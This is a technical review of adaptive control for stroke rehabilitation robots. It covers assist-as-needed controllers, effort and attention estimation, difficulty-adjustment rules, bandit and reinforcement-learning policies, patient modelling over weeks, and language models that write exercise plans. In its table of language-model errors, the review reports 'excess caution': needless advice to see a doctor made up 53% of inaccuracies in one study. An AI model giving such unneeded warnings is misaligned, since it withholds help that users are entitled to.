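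The patient and the robot therefore correct the same error together. If both forget, meaning that their effort fades when there is little error to correct, both continue to contribute. If only the patient forgets, the robot increases its help until the error disappears, and the patient's effort then fades a little. The hand sinks, the robot makes up the difference, and this repeats until the robot is carrying the whole arm.

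Wolbrecht and colleagues showed this in 11 people at least six months after a stroke. They used Pneu-WREX, an air-powered exoskeleton that supports the arm in three dimensions. A patient may need more help holding her arm high than low, so the software stores the assistance as a map of 120 points, 10 cm apart, with a force in three directions at each. It updates the map continuously during the movement. If there were no error, the force near the hand would fall by about 63% in 10 seconds, while the forces stored for distant points would barely change.

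To choose the forgetting rate, the researchers asked a few pilot participants to go limp and raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring their arms to the target. They used the highest rate at which the robot still succeeded.

In the main test, patients followed a target back and forth between two points 30 cm apart, 20 times with forgetting and 20 times without. Without forgetting, the robot ended up carrying nearly 100% of the arm's weight, even for people with mild impairment. With forgetting, the robot gave more help to people with lower Fugl-Meyer scores, and the average error stayed under 2 cm. In another version, patients relaxed for the first five back-and-forth movements and then began to try. With forgetting, the robot reduced its force once they joined in, but without forgetting its force stayed high.

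Because the same patients did the same task under both settings, the result is good evidence that the forgetting term made them work harder. The study did not test whether harder work led to better recovery.

### Controllers that estimate effort or attention

Position error cannot show whether a patient is trying, so some recent controllers add muscle or brain signals. In *Promoting active participation in robot-aided rehabilitation via machine learning and impedance control*, Tamantini, Langlois and colleagues (2025) fitted a medical robot arm with a cuff containing four pressure sensors and EMG electrodes over the biceps. Five healthy people raised and lowered a straight arm with the robot, sometimes relaxing and sometimes trying. A linear classifier distinguished relaxing from trying with 75.3% accuracy, and the researchers converted its output into a participation score from 0 to 1.

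The spring's stiffness stayed at 500 newtons per metre throughout, while the score changed the speed of the target point. The target stopped when participation fell below the person's average from the first 15 repetitions, and moved at half or full speed when participation was above that average.

Ten other healthy people tested the controller, five with the adaptive speed and five with a constant one. Muscle activity rose by about 130% in the adaptive group and hardly at all in the other. But the researchers added up muscle activity over the whole exercise, which takes longer when the target waits, so some of the increase probably comes from the extra time. The mechanical work is stronger evidence. Before the change, people's arms weighed on the robot as it lifted them, which counts as negative work. In the adaptive group, the work rose from −33 to +4 joules, so on balance they had begun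 to push with the movement. In the constant group, it fell from −44 to −53 joules.

With this design, a patient too weak to raise her score would get no help, because the robot waits for her to raise it first. A clinical version would need a time limit after which the robot helps anyway.

*A Flow-Theoretic Multimodal Control Framework Fusing Mental and Physical Engagement* adds EEG to distinguish people who cannot produce force from people who are not paying attention. Its elbow exoskeleton computes an attention score from EEG and an effort score from EMG, then responds according to the combination of the two. Stiffness here is measured in newton-metres of torque per radian of elbow error.

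| Attention | Muscle effort | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Almost no assistance force, firm spring (about 10) |
| Low | High | Almost no assistance force, firm spring (about 8) to draw attention back to the task |
| High | Low | Peaks of assistance of about 2.3 N, moderate spring (about 5) |
| Low | Low | Peaks of about 2 N, soft spring (about 2) so that it doesn't drag a limp arm |

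Ten healthy volunteers, aged 23 on average, tracked a moving target with a 1.2 kg weight on the wrist. The combined controller applied an average assistance force of 0.51 newtons, compared with 1.85 newtons for a controller that used EMG alone. Tracking error was nearly the same with both, at about 10 degrees.

The reduction in assistance is smaller than it looks, because the published force leaves out the spring. At a stiffness of 10, an error of 10 degrees (0.174 radians) produces a spring torque of about 1.7 newton-metres, while a force of 0.51 newtons acting 25 cm from the elbow, roughly the length of a forearm, produces about 0.13. The robot may therefore have replaced one kind of guidance with another. The time people spent with both scores high rose from 4.6% to 42.8%, but the controller uses those same two scores to adjust its assistance, so the increase mainly shows that it worked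 as designed.

The setup time for EEG is hard to justify on this evidence. Stiffening the robot when attention drops could also work poorly for stroke survivors with impaired attention, and nobody has tried it with patients.

### Controllers that infer the goal or the quality of movement

A patient who lifts a cup to a higher shelf than the robot expects will appear to be making an error. If the software misclassifies this as weakness, the robot adds force that opposes her movement. If it misclassifies a sagging arm as a change of goal, the robot lowers the planned path and doesn't provide the help she needs.

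*Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals to distinguish a new goal from lost strength. Steady pushing against the robot suggests a new goal. Muscles that are active but produce less torque than they did during calibration suggest lost strength, for example from fatigue. The software uses both signals to set a number, α, between 0 and 1. α sets how much the software changes the path, and 1 − α sets how much it changes its estimate of the person's strength.

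Nine healthy people moved to low, middle and high targets with different loads, and the robot was not told the target height. The average tracking error was about 1 degree with this method and 2.3 degrees when the software estimated both quantities without α. A conventional controller with a fixed path had an error of 7.3 degrees, but it could not follow a change of height, so the version without α is the fairer comparison. After a tiring exercise, the strength estimates fell and the robot's assistance rose at all three heights. In stroke patients, opposing muscles that contract together could disrupt the relation between muscle activity and torque that the method depends on.

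*Intelligent Robot-Aided, Task-Oriented Physiotherapy Method for Upper Limb Rehabilitation* (Falkowski, Jeznach and colleagues, 2026) describes an exoskeleton that bases its help on how the patient performs an everyday task. A physiotherapist first guides the patient through a task, such as pouring a drink, while the exoskeleton records it. The software matches the recording to known tasks, then checks later attempts for compensation and functional errors and for deviations from the path. It gives more help when it finds a serious error and less otherwise. The robot uses admittance control, the reverse of impedance control, which means it measures the patient's force and calculates how far to move in response.

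This study included 34 adult patients, aged 36 on average, with a mixture of heart, neurological and orthopaedic conditions. In a single session, each patient did six tasks with the context-aware controller, with a constant setting and with a physiotherapist.

The context-aware controller made little difference to muscle activity. Of 48 comparisons with the constant setting (eight muscles in six tasks), 42 showed no significant difference, five favoured the context-aware controller and one favoured the constant setting. The researchers tested each comparison separately in each direction at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests, so about five significant results would be expected by chance. Averaged over all muscles and tasks, muscle activity was about 6% higher with the context-aware controller.

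The advantage over the physiotherapist looks much larger, with total muscle activity three times as high, but the robot sessions were slower and the muscles were active for about three times as long. Dividing total activity by active time gives nearly the same activity per second, about 31 units with the robot and 33 with the physiotherapist. Falkowski and colleagues acknowledge the difference in duration and add that holding the body steady inside an exoskeleton may itself take effort.

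In some tasks, people also bent and straightened the elbow less and raised the shoulder more with the context-aware controller. The researchers interpreted this as less compensation, but it could be a disadvantage for someone who needs to practise straightening the elbow. The planned follow-up with Fugl-Meyer and ARAT scores would help show whether the change is beneficial.

### Helping, resisting and enlarging errors

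The spring formula also covers training that makes movement harder. If the target point stays still and K is zero, only the damper remains, and the robot resists in proportion to the hand's speed. If K is negative, the robot pushes the hand further from the path. This force grows with the error, so it needs a firm limit.

| Approach | Who it is argued to suit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | People who cannot finish the movement alone, or who would give up | Modest reductions in impairment, with a risk of slacking |
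| Resisting | Mostly people with mild impairment, who can already complete the movement | No significant difference from helping in a randomised trial in chronic stroke |
| Enlarging errors | People who can reach the target, but with a curved or uneven movement | Straighter reaches and more even steps after short training; lasting benefit unknown |

The evidence in the table comes from a 2009 review by Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer. Assistance may help by letting people repeat movements they could not otherwise make, stretching stiff muscles and keeping them motivated. The argument against it, apart from slacking, is that guidance changes the task, because someone who learns to reach while a robot corrects her does not have to find the corrections herself.

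A robot can also enlarge a user's errors instead of reducing them. The brain adapts its movements in response to errors, so a bigger error should produce a stronger correction. When a robot exaggerated the curve in the reaches of people with chronic stroke, their reaches were straighter for a while after it stopped. This approach makes little sense for someone who cannot reach the target at all, since she already makes larger errors than she can correct.

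Exercise studies without robots provide good evidence for resistance training, and a robot can introduce resistance gradually by supporting less of the arm's weight. If the support drops from 100% to 80%, the patient must lift the other 20%. Assistance and resistance are therefore on one scale, and a patient may move along it as she recovers.

### Signs of a badly tuned controller

The developer has to look at the error and the help together, because a robot that does all the work also tracks well.

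| What the log or the patient shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Very small errors, and help that never falls | f too close to 1, so the patient may be slacking | Lower f and see whether she takes over |
| The hand stops short by the same distance each time although she is trying | Too much forgetting, or g too low | Raise f, or raise g in small steps |
| Help swings up and down from one reach to the next | g too high | Halve g |
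| The handle shakes when she grips it firmly | Too much force feedback, or a delay in the force signal | Stop the session, then reduce the feedback or the filtering |
| She pushes against the robot at the same point in every movement | The path does not suit her | Record a new path |
| A burst of effort at the start, then none | She is riding the robot | Make the help depend on effort throughout the movement |
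| The target stands still while she strains | The participation threshold is too high | Lower it and add a time limit |

The swings can be predicted. Suppose the spring is 100 newtons per metre, so that each missing newton of support lets the hand sink 1 cm, and the patient's own effort stays the same. If f is 0.9, a g above 90 newtons per metre gives her too much help on one reach and too little on the next. Above 190, the swings get larger each time until the motors hit their limit. Shaking comes instead from filtering, which smooths a noisy force signal but also delays it, so the robot reacts to a push that has already ended. Falkowski and colleagues warn that the risk of shaking is greatest when the software makes the robot feel light.

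Before a patient uses new settings, a healthy tester can repeat part of Wolbrecht and colleagues' procedure by going limp in the robot for a few movements and then starting to work. If the robot does not bring the limp arm to the target, the settings will give the weakest patients too little help. If the help does not fall once the tester starts to work, the settings will allow slacking.

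## Choosing exercises, repetitions and spoken instructions

After a movement, the robot has a few seconds or minutes to decide what the patient should do next, how many times, and what to say about it. Most designs aim for a task that the patient can manage with effort, but not every time. This follows the Challenge Point Framework, a theory of motor learning. *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees* uses the framework to separate two kinds of difficulty. Nominal difficulty depends only on the task, so a 30 cm reach is harder than a 10 cm reach for anybody. Functional difficulty is how hard the task is for a particular person. According to the theory, people learn most when functional difficulty is intermediate, because an easy task gives them little information about their errors and a very hard one gives them more than they can use.

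### Promotion and demotion rules

The simplest method is a set of difficulty levels with a rule for moving up and down. It needs no training data, only a few thresholds that a therapist can set. *HemiBot* (Soldi, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. The robot's hand sweeps along an arc in front of the patient, who has spatial neglect and tries to follow it with her left arm. The hand moves 10 degrees to either side at the easiest level and 20 at the hardest. The score for each repetition is the percentage of camera frames in which her arm points within 10 degrees of the robot's hand and her wrist is within 50 cm of it. She repeats any attempt that scores below 25%.

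After each session, the software applies three rules:

- If at least half of the attempts failed, the next session is one level easier.
- If the average score is 75 or more, the next session is one level harder.
- If the average is between 25 and 75, the level stays the same.

The team chose the thresholds with rehabilitation specialists in Pavia and cites earlier robot studies with target success rates of 70% or 75%.

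Sixteen healthy adults tested the system. Eight did every repetition correctly. The other eight followed a script of six attempts, keeping the arm in their lap three times, following half of the arc once and performing correctly twice. The robot promoted the first group and demoted the second, which was the correct decision for all 16 participants. In all 120 repetitions, its scores fell in the same band as those from a laboratory motion-capture system.

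These results show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules suit patients. The scripted scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, and only one repetition came close to a boundary, where a briefly hidden wrist could change the outcome. Soldi and colleagues suggest a 5-point buffer around the upper threshold, so that a patient whose scores stay near 75 does not change level after every session.

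In the half-arc attempts, the volunteers ignored the left side, as a patient with neglect might, and scored about 50, which the software accepts. A patient who ignored the left side in every repetition would keep passing and stay on the same level indefinitely. Separate scores for the left and right sides would reveal this.

The three rules also fail to cover some sessions. If a patient scores 0, 0, 30, 30 and 30, her two failures are too few to move her down a level, but her average of 18 is too low for her to stay at the same level.

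If difficulty can change in small steps, a rule can keep the patient near a chosen success rate. Suppose the robot moves the target 1 cm further away after each hit and 3 cm closer after each miss. The distance settles where the patient hits the target three times out of four, because three small steps out cancel one large step back. A rule like this is enough when one setting controls the difficulty, the result of each attempt is clear, and a wrong step does little harm.

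### Trying options and keeping the best

When the options have no natural order, such as two games or two styles of encouragement, a developer can use a bandit algorithm instead of a ladder. The program tries each option, records the average result, and increasingly picks the one that has done best so far, while still testing the others occasionally.

The amount of data a robot needs depends on how much the options differ. If a patient finishes 80% of her sets with one game and 50% with another, about 36 sets of each are enough to tell them apart reliably. If the rates are 70% and 60%, it takes about 350 sets of each, more than most patients will do. A robot can therefore learn one patient's strong preferences within a few sessions, but it has to pool data from many patients to learn subtle ones.

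An option can also lose its effect with use and regain it with rest. A joke that works on Monday may annoy the patient by Friday and work again a month later. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*. They argue that existing algorithms for it can settle on a few options too quickly for researchers to measure what works across a population, so a program needs to keep testing. In therapy, it should test only options that would be safe for the patient even if they turned out to be the worse choice.

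### When choices affect later sets

A bandit usually judges an option by its immediate result. Reinforcement learning also considers later effects, such as a hard set leaving the patient too tired for the next one. But it needs far more data, and the program takes many poor actions while it learns. *NeuRehab* (2025) gives this as the reason to train in a simulator, where mistakes cannot hurt a patient or damage the robot.

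Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) point out in *Introducing CARESSER* that one reward rarely suits everyone with cognitive impairment. Their robot gave hints and encouragement to older people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment during memory and attention exercises. A therapist first ran the exercises, and the program inferred a reward from the help the therapist gave. A simulator of each patient, based on the therapist's knowledge and updated after each session, then generated more data. In tests with 22 people, the robot's help eventually matched the therapist's preferences, and participants performed more steadily with the robot than with the therapist. Practice may explain some of this, because the robot sessions came second.

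| Method | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and demotion rule | Thresholds from a therapist | One setting that runs from easy to hard |
| Bandit | Tens to hundreds of tries per option | Unordered options with quick effects |
| Reinforcement learning | Often thousands of sessions, mostly simulated | Choices that affect later sets |
| Learning from a therapist | Recordings of the therapist working with patients | Good help that is easier to show than to score |

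### A repetition policy trained on simulated patients

Bettosi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide how many repetitions their robot should request in each of a session's 18 sets. They based their simulated patients on sessions in which clinicians had played patients. In those sessions, a researcher controlled the robot and requested four or six repetitions per set, while the clinicians acted as if this was too few, too many or about right.

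The team identified three types of patient from 63 sessions. When the robot asked for too much, patients with high tolerance managed 87% of the repetitions and rated their exertion 4.4 on average, while those with low tolerance managed 18% and rated it 6.0. The team also identified six patterns for a patient's day, such as staying steady, slowly tiring or struggling throughout.

In the simulator, the day's pattern and some random variation determine how many repetitions the patient can manage in each set. She does as many as the robot asks for, or as many as she can if it asks for more. Her exertion is 3 when the request matches her ability, and moves towards 0 or 10 as the gap approaches five repetitions.

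Before each set the policy has three inputs: the set number, the patient's type, and her average over the last two sets as a percentage of her plan. Its action is to change the planned number of repetitions by up to 70% in either direction. The reward for each set is:

R = 0.8 × (achieved ÷ expected repetitions)² + 0.2 × (1 − (exertion − 3)² ÷ α)

The expected repetitions are the number the simulated patient can manage in that set. The constant α controls how steeply the reward falls as exertion moves away from 3, and it equals 3 when exertion is from 3 to 8. If the patient completes all the expected repetitions, the reward is 1 at an exertion of 3, about 0.73 at 5 and about −0.07 at 7. The software then rescales the total to between −1 and 1.

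Training the policy took 100,000 simulated sets, or about 5,555 sessions, which would take a real patient exercising five days a week 21 years. The trained policy averaged 13.8 out of 18 points per session. The table shows how many repetitions it requested beyond the patient's ability, averaged over the session, for three kinds of day.

| Day | Low tolerance | Average tolerance | High tolerance |
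|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Steady | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Struggling | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.10 |

On struggling days, average exertion was between 3.7 and 4.7, above the target of 3. One reason is that at the start of a session the policy has no information about how the user is doing that day, so it begins near the plan and cuts back only by the third set. Bettosi and colleagues propose starting each session with a short assessment.

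The reward also penalizes asking for too few repetitions more than asking for too many. Suppose the patient can do seven repetitions. If the robot asks for six, the first part of the reward falls from 0.8 to 0.59, so the total is at most 0.79. If it asks for eight and this raises her exertion to 4, the total is 0.93. Asking for one too few therefore loses at least three times as much reward as asking for one too many. Asking for slightly too many also helps the robot learn her limit, because a patient who completes every request gives no sign of how many more she could do. On good days, the policy was slow to learn this for patients with low tolerance and asked for 0.76 repetitions too few on average.

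The policy does not take the patient's own answer as an input. Her exertion affects the reward during training, but once the policy is fixed, it makes the same next request after a finished set whether she calls it exhausting or easy.

The simulator also leaves out tiredness that the robot causes. The day's pattern fixes what the patient can do in set 10, however hard the robot worked her in sets 1 to 9. This removes the main reason for choosing reinforcement learning over a simpler method. The simulator omits pain, poor technique and refusal too. A hand-written rule, such as asking for one repetition more than the average of the last two sets, would use nearly the same information as the learned policy, but the paper doesn't compare the two. The next useful test would be to compare them in a simulator where hard sets make later ones harder.

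### Choosing movements by muscle activity

Setting a number of repetitions requires choosing a movement first. Parra and colleagues' model, which they adjust to each new user, helps with that choice by working out the on-screen path from the muscle pattern a therapist wants.

The model encodes the path separately from the person's way of moving and can generate many plausible paths for one muscle pattern. If these paths differ widely, the therapist should collect more data from the patient before using any of them.

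The researchers trained the model on ten healthy people doing tasks along a single axis, then tested it on new people and irregular paths. They report an average error below 8%, but this is a mean squared error. Its square root is about 0.28, so the typical deviation is closer to 28% on the same scale. A simpler neural network predicted the irregular paths about as well, but did worse with new people on familiar tasks.

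In a live test, the team generated a path from one participant's muscle activity and asked five healthy people to follow it. Their muscle activity differed from the target by about 15% on average. This is encouraging, but the test covered a single muscle pattern and had no comparison path, so it doesn't show how close people would have come on a different path. The team has not yet tried the method with moving arms or with patients. A therapist would also need to know which muscle pattern to request, and researchers still disagree about which patterns count as healthy.

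### When to speak and what to say

In all but two of the studies covered by *Use of Socially Assistive Robots in Physiotherapy*, the robots gave spoken feedback, encouragement or instructions. Few studies examine how often the robots should speak. Kaushik and Simmons (2026), in *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot*, showed 100 people over 60 videos of a robot coaching someone through arm exercises. The videos varied in how often the robot spoke, and how often it reacted with its face and body when it stayed silent.

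| Frequency | Praise after | Correction after | Silent reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 good repetitions in a row | 1 faulty repetition | Every time |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | Half the time |
| Low | 4 | 3 | A quarter of the time |

Two exercise professionals advised the researchers to have the robot wait for a pattern before commenting, and to praise a person who corrects a fault. The robot also left at least three seconds between messages and commented on form before speed. It phrased corrections as encouragement, for example "Nice job, can you speed up a little on the next few?"

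Viewers found medium and high amounts of speech more helpful than low, and high clearer than medium. They rated medium amounts of silent reactions as more helpful and better timed than low. But they were watching someone else exercise, and a patient concentrating on a difficult reach may find the same amount of talk distracting. People also don't necessarily learn more from feedback they like. Kaushik and Simmons cite a study of people learning a complex movement in which very frequent feedback was less effective. A medium amount of feedback is a sensible starting point, provided the patient can change it.

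HemiBot's spoken feedback also depends on the score. After each repetition, the robot picks a message at random from a set written for that score band, to avoid repeating itself. A patient who ignored the left half of the arc would hear a message meant for an acceptable attempt. The team has not yet evaluated how people respond to the messages.

### Language models that write exercise plans

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The AI recommendation paradox*, reviewed 24 studies of exercise advice from language models and found safety flaws in 14. Their definition of a flaw is broad enough to include failing to screen people before exercise, but some examples are serious. The table pairs the main types of error with possible safeguards.

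| Error | Example from the review | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous exercise | Heavy lifting and rapid head movements for someone with diabetic eye disease, who could suffer a detached retina | Code that blocks exercises by diagnosis |
| Wrong dose | Starting loads and heart rates too high for a beginner with obesity | Fixed caps on load and repetitions |
| Omission | Advice that covered 41% of what the guidelines contain | A template with required fields |
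| Excess caution | Needless advice to see a doctor first, which made up 53% of the inaccuracies in one study | Screening results in the prompt |
| Difficult wording | Text that needs a university-level reader | A reading-level check and a word limit |

According to the review's abstract, plans from language models did worse than those from human experts in five of six comparisons. But its table lists only three trials with a human-written plan, and the human plan did better in all three. In at least one, a personal trainer also supervised and adjusted the sessions, which may have affected the result as well as the written plan.

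The review covers studies up to June 2025, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. In *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation* (2026), experts found no overtly unsafe recommendations in DeepSeek's plans for simulated heart patients. *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 809 questions about sport and health coaching. Every model scored 100% on questions with a single correct option, but between 81% and 92% on open questions such as writing a training plan. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on questions with several correct options and lowest on open ones, so multiple-choice results are a poor basis for choosing a model.

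The ranking is less reliable. Three language models marked the open answers, and each matched the experts' agreed marks on only 62% to 76% of criteria, compared with 81% to 86% for individual experts. One of the three, GPT-5.2, was also among the models being ranked and came second.

Human experts also disagree about exercise plans. For *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 write 45 plans for three fictional patients with complex conditions. Adding exercise guidelines to the prompt raised the average safety score from 3.69 to 4.07 out of 5, but a more elaborate prompt brought it back to 3.69. The three experts who scored the plans hardly agreed, with an intraclass correlation of 0.139, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some put contraindications first, while others cared more about whether the plan was practical and progressed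 fast enough. A developer who relies on one expert's approval may therefore be measuring that expert's priorities.

Safety questions deserve a separate test, because averaging them with rehabilitation questions could hide a model's weakness on safety. In *Large Language Models in Shoulder Dislocation*, a study of the advice models give on the injury, Ayas, Sözlü and colleagues (2026) found significant differences between models on medical and safety questions, but none in accuracy or quality on rehabilitation questions.

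### Language models that run a session

Language models may be more useful for wording messages than for deciding how much exercise a patient should do. In one study that He and colleagues review, assessors preferred GPT-4's short, timely support messages for heart patients to those written by laypeople and by health professionals. A robot can use a language model to word its messages while ordinary code chooses the exercise and the number of repetitions.

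*A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a small tabletop robot that guides students with anxiety through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Similarly, fixed modules set the content and order of the steps, and GPT-4o generates dialogue within them. After early users and therapists asked for more natural conversation that kept its structure, the team changed the prompts to produce shorter replies. In a laboratory session with 103 people, stress and anxiety fell between the start and the end, but this doesn't show how much the robot or its dialogue contributed, since the exercises alone might have had the same effect. Four people also used the system at home for six weeks and rated it easy to use.

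*SherpaAI* (2026) gives the language model more control. The exercise routine is fixed, but the model comments during each exercise and calculates the rest periods. In a plank, a timer runs only while the person's form is correct. The model speaks at the halfway point, in the last 10% of the time, and whenever form slips. It then sets the rest period based on how long the person held the plank, their heart rate and their fatigue. The main safeguard is an instruction to act as a "cautious and certified fitness professional whose primary goal is user safety". This makes careful advice more likely but can't guarantee a safe rest period, so a therapy robot would also need a minimum rest enforced in code.

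*Keepace.ai* (2026), a report on a language model for sport and health, describes firmer rules that cap repetitions of exercises that bend at the hips, require rest between exercises that use the same movement pattern, and ban high-impact movements late in a session, when tiredness reduces control. The developers also base explanations on literature that experts selected. But a filter removes content that prescribes rehabilitation, so developers of therapy robots cannot rely on a fitness model like this to account for a patient's treatment.

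The robot has to be given the therapist's plan. In *Human–AI co-research on design and evaluation of Embodied Conversational Agent* (2026), rehabilitation experts tried a talking robot head and found that it often used several clinical terms in one reply and wasn't personal enough. They recommended giving it the patient's rehabilitation plan, with each exercise described step by step, and showing pictures or videos alongside the speech. Software should also check each sentence against the chosen settings before the robot speaks, because the model could still generate "eight repetitions" when the setting is six.

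## Updating the robot's model of a patient over weeks

The settings for each session depend on data the robot stored about the patient in earlier sessions. The robot has no such data on the first day, and after a month some of its data is out of date because the patient's arm has changed. Much of the data also comes from movements the robot assisted.

### From the group average to the individual

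A robot can begin with data from other patients and rely on them less as the new patient's own results come in:

estimate = (n × own mean + k × group mean) ÷ (n + k)

The robot can estimate how many repetitions per set a new patient can manage by combining her own average with that of a group of patients. After n sessions, the estimate is (n × her average + k × the group average) ÷ (n + k), where k is the weight of the group, counted in sessions. Suppose the group averages 8 repetitions, k is 6, and the new patient can manage 5. The robot asks for 8 on the first day. After 3 sessions the estimate is (15 + 48) ÷ 9 = 7. After 12 sessions, or four weeks at three sessions a week, it is (60 + 48) ÷ 18 = 6, which is still one repetition too many.

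In the standard statistical model, the right k is the variance of one patient's results from session to session divided by the variance between patients, so k is smaller when patients differ more. If both standard deviations are 2 repetitions, k is 1, and the estimate after 3 sessions is 5.75. Stroke patients differ too much from one another for a k of 6, which suits a group whose members are much alike.

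Software can also estimate these variances from the data. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a health app that uses this method, known as partial pooling. With little data, the estimated difference between people may wrongly be zero, which makes k infinite. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) discourages this in a simulator of physical activity with a starting assumption that gives zero probability density to there being no differences between people.

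Even with the best k, the robot's first request is the group average, which is too much for about half the patients. It is safer to start near the lower end of the group's range. If patients' averages are spread around 8 repetitions with a standard deviation of 2, about 93% of patients can manage 5. Starting everyone at 5 overloads few people, though it gives stronger patients some easy sets. But a patient who completes 5 out of 5 has shown only that she can do at least 5. If the robot records 5 as her mean, it will keep asking her for 5, so some sets have to continue until she chooses to stop or reaches a safe maximum.

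Testing each patient before training is better still. In *Assessment-driven selection and adaptation of exercise difficulty in robot-assisted therapy* (Metzger, Lambercy and colleagues, 2014), a hand robot measured how far six stroke patients could open the hand and turn the forearm, and the smallest difference in finger distance or stiffness they could feel. The software used the results to set each person's difficulty levels, aiming for a 70% success rate. Patients averaged 62% at the start and 64% over the four weeks. All six had mild impairment, and there was no comparison group that started at a default difficulty. *Technology-Assisted Rehabilitation Gym for at-home Training (TARGeT) for stroke survivors*, the protocol for a home study with a portable successor to the robot, reports that later studies found recovery with this approach no worse than with the same dose of conventional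 therapy.

A simpler option is to group patients by severity. In the randomised trial *Clinical efficacy and cortical network modulation*, patients with Fugl-Meyer scores of 18 to 30 began with more help and simple reaches, those with scores of 31 to 45 began with moderate help, and those with scores of 46 or above began with little help or with resistance.

The group also has to resemble the patient in ways that are easy to overlook. Bennett, Sabanovic and colleagues (2023) put robot pets with sensor collars in 26 homes in the United States and South Korea for about three weeks (*Enabling robotic pets to autonomously adapt their own behaviors to enhance therapeutic effects*). Models that recognised what people were doing with the pet reached nearly 84% accuracy within one country but did much worse in the other, probably because the homes differed.

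Data from healthy people can still be a useful start. *ReactEMG Stroke* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model trained on muscle signals from more than 650 people without stroke to three women with chronic stroke. The model detects whether the wearer of a motorised hand brace is trying to open, close or relax the hand. The strictest measure was the share of changes in intention that the model recognised promptly and then held without flickering. The model scored 13% before adaptation and 61% after, compared with 42% for a model trained only on the patient's own data. Even the adapted model therefore failed on about four changes in ten. Each woman supplied about five minutes of recordings. For the two with milder impairment, one opening and one closing attempt gave most of the benefit, but the third needed more.

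### When the patient changes

The averaging formula gives a session from the first week as much weight as yesterday's. If a patient managed 5 repetitions in each of 12 sessions and then 8 in each of the next 6, her own mean is still only 6.

Research on forecasting recovery suggests that a patient's latest measurement provides most of the information useful for prediction. *Can machine learning improve on the early prediction of upper limb recovery* (van der Gun, Meskers and colleagues, 2025) predicted what patients' ARAT scores would be six months after a stroke. The median error was 4.3 points for predictions made in the first week and 2.7 for those made at six weeks. Adding older measurements to the latest one did not significantly improve the predictions. In an earlier study, *Computerised patient-specific prediction of the recovery profile of upper limb capacity*, the median error fell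 from 8.4 points with one early measurement to 2.3 with seven, but much of that gain probably came from measuring later. The errors in the 2025 study were largest for patients whose arms were weakest at the start, who also need the most careful robot settings.

The robot's model should also account for time away from training. *Long-term forecasting of a motor outcome following rehabilitation in chronic stroke* (Schweighofer, Ye and colleagues, 2023) models recovery as the result of supervised training, the patient's own practice and forgetting. If a patient takes a three-week holiday, her last six sessions show what she could do before she left, so the first session back should start at a lower level.

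Developers have three main ways to keep the patient model current. A sliding window averages only the most recent sessions. Change detection compares each result with an expected value and flags differences that persist. *Point of View on Outcome Prediction Models in Post-Stroke Motor Recovery* suggests using predicted recovery curves for this, much as doctors use growth charts for children. Periodic recalibration repeats a standard test at fixed intervals.

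| Method | One bad day | Steady recovery | New beta-blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Lowers the estimate until that day drops out of the window | Lags by about half the window | Mixes old and new heart rates until the window refills |
| Change detection | Usually ignores it | Flags it late, unless the expected value rises too | Flags a shift after a few sessions, but not its cause |
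| Periodic recalibration | Misleads if the test falls on that day | Catches up at each test | Stays wrong until the next test |

The length of the window is a compromise between smoothing out bad days and responding quickly to a relapse. If a patient who normally does 8 repetitions manages only 2 on a bad day, a six-session average falls to 7 and a three-session average falls to 6. But the three-session average will follow a real relapse twice as fast.

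A running total can distinguish one bad day from a lasting decline. For example, a robot that expects 8 repetitions per session could subtract an allowance of 1 from each session's shortfall and add the result to the total, which never goes below zero. It raises a flag when the total reaches 4. If the patient manages only 4 repetitions one day, the total rises to 3, and three normal sessions bring it back to zero. If she drops to 6 repetitions and stays there, the total grows by 1 each session and the robot raises the flag at the fourth. Sudden weakness or chest pain must trigger an alert immediately, whatever the total.

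These methods work well together. The window can set the daily targets, and the running total can prompt a question to the therapist. The robot can recalibrate every week or two and after any known event. When staff record a new beta-blocker, the robot should discard its heart-rate baseline but keep its record of the patient's reaching, which is still valid.

The signals may also change while ability stays the same. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) studies how the signals drift as the muscles' condition changes, using muscle activity recorded from five stroke survivors on two days at least a week apart. This drift is another reason to test a model on recordings from a later day.

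### Scores recorded with the robot's help

The most serious problem with the patient model is that the robot's help raises the scores stored in it, so software can wrongly count the higher scores as recovery.

*Hybrid robot & FES rehabilitation after stroke* (Cazenave, Höhler and colleagues, 2026) measured patients' performance with and without assistance. Patients in the first months after a stroke followed a moving target on a screen by bending the wrist, with help from a robot, electrical stimulation of the muscles, or both. Each session had ten unassisted trials, then 30 assisted ones. In the 32 patients analysed, help cut the tracking error by about 13% of the target's range, and the weakest patients gained most. Unassisted tracking did not improve consistently in any group over three sessions. A robot that compared the first unassisted trials with the latest assisted ones would still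 have recorded clear progress. The researchers think three sessions were too few for learning, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless.

Adaptation can also hide real progress. *User-centered development of a personalized adaptive mirror therapy for upper-limb post-stroke rehabilitation* describes a pilot study in which four stroke patients trained in virtual reality for up to 13 sessions. The system adjusted its assistance after each block to keep performance around 80%. A patient's score in such a system stays flat whether she recovers or declines, so her recovery or decline shows only in how much help she gets.

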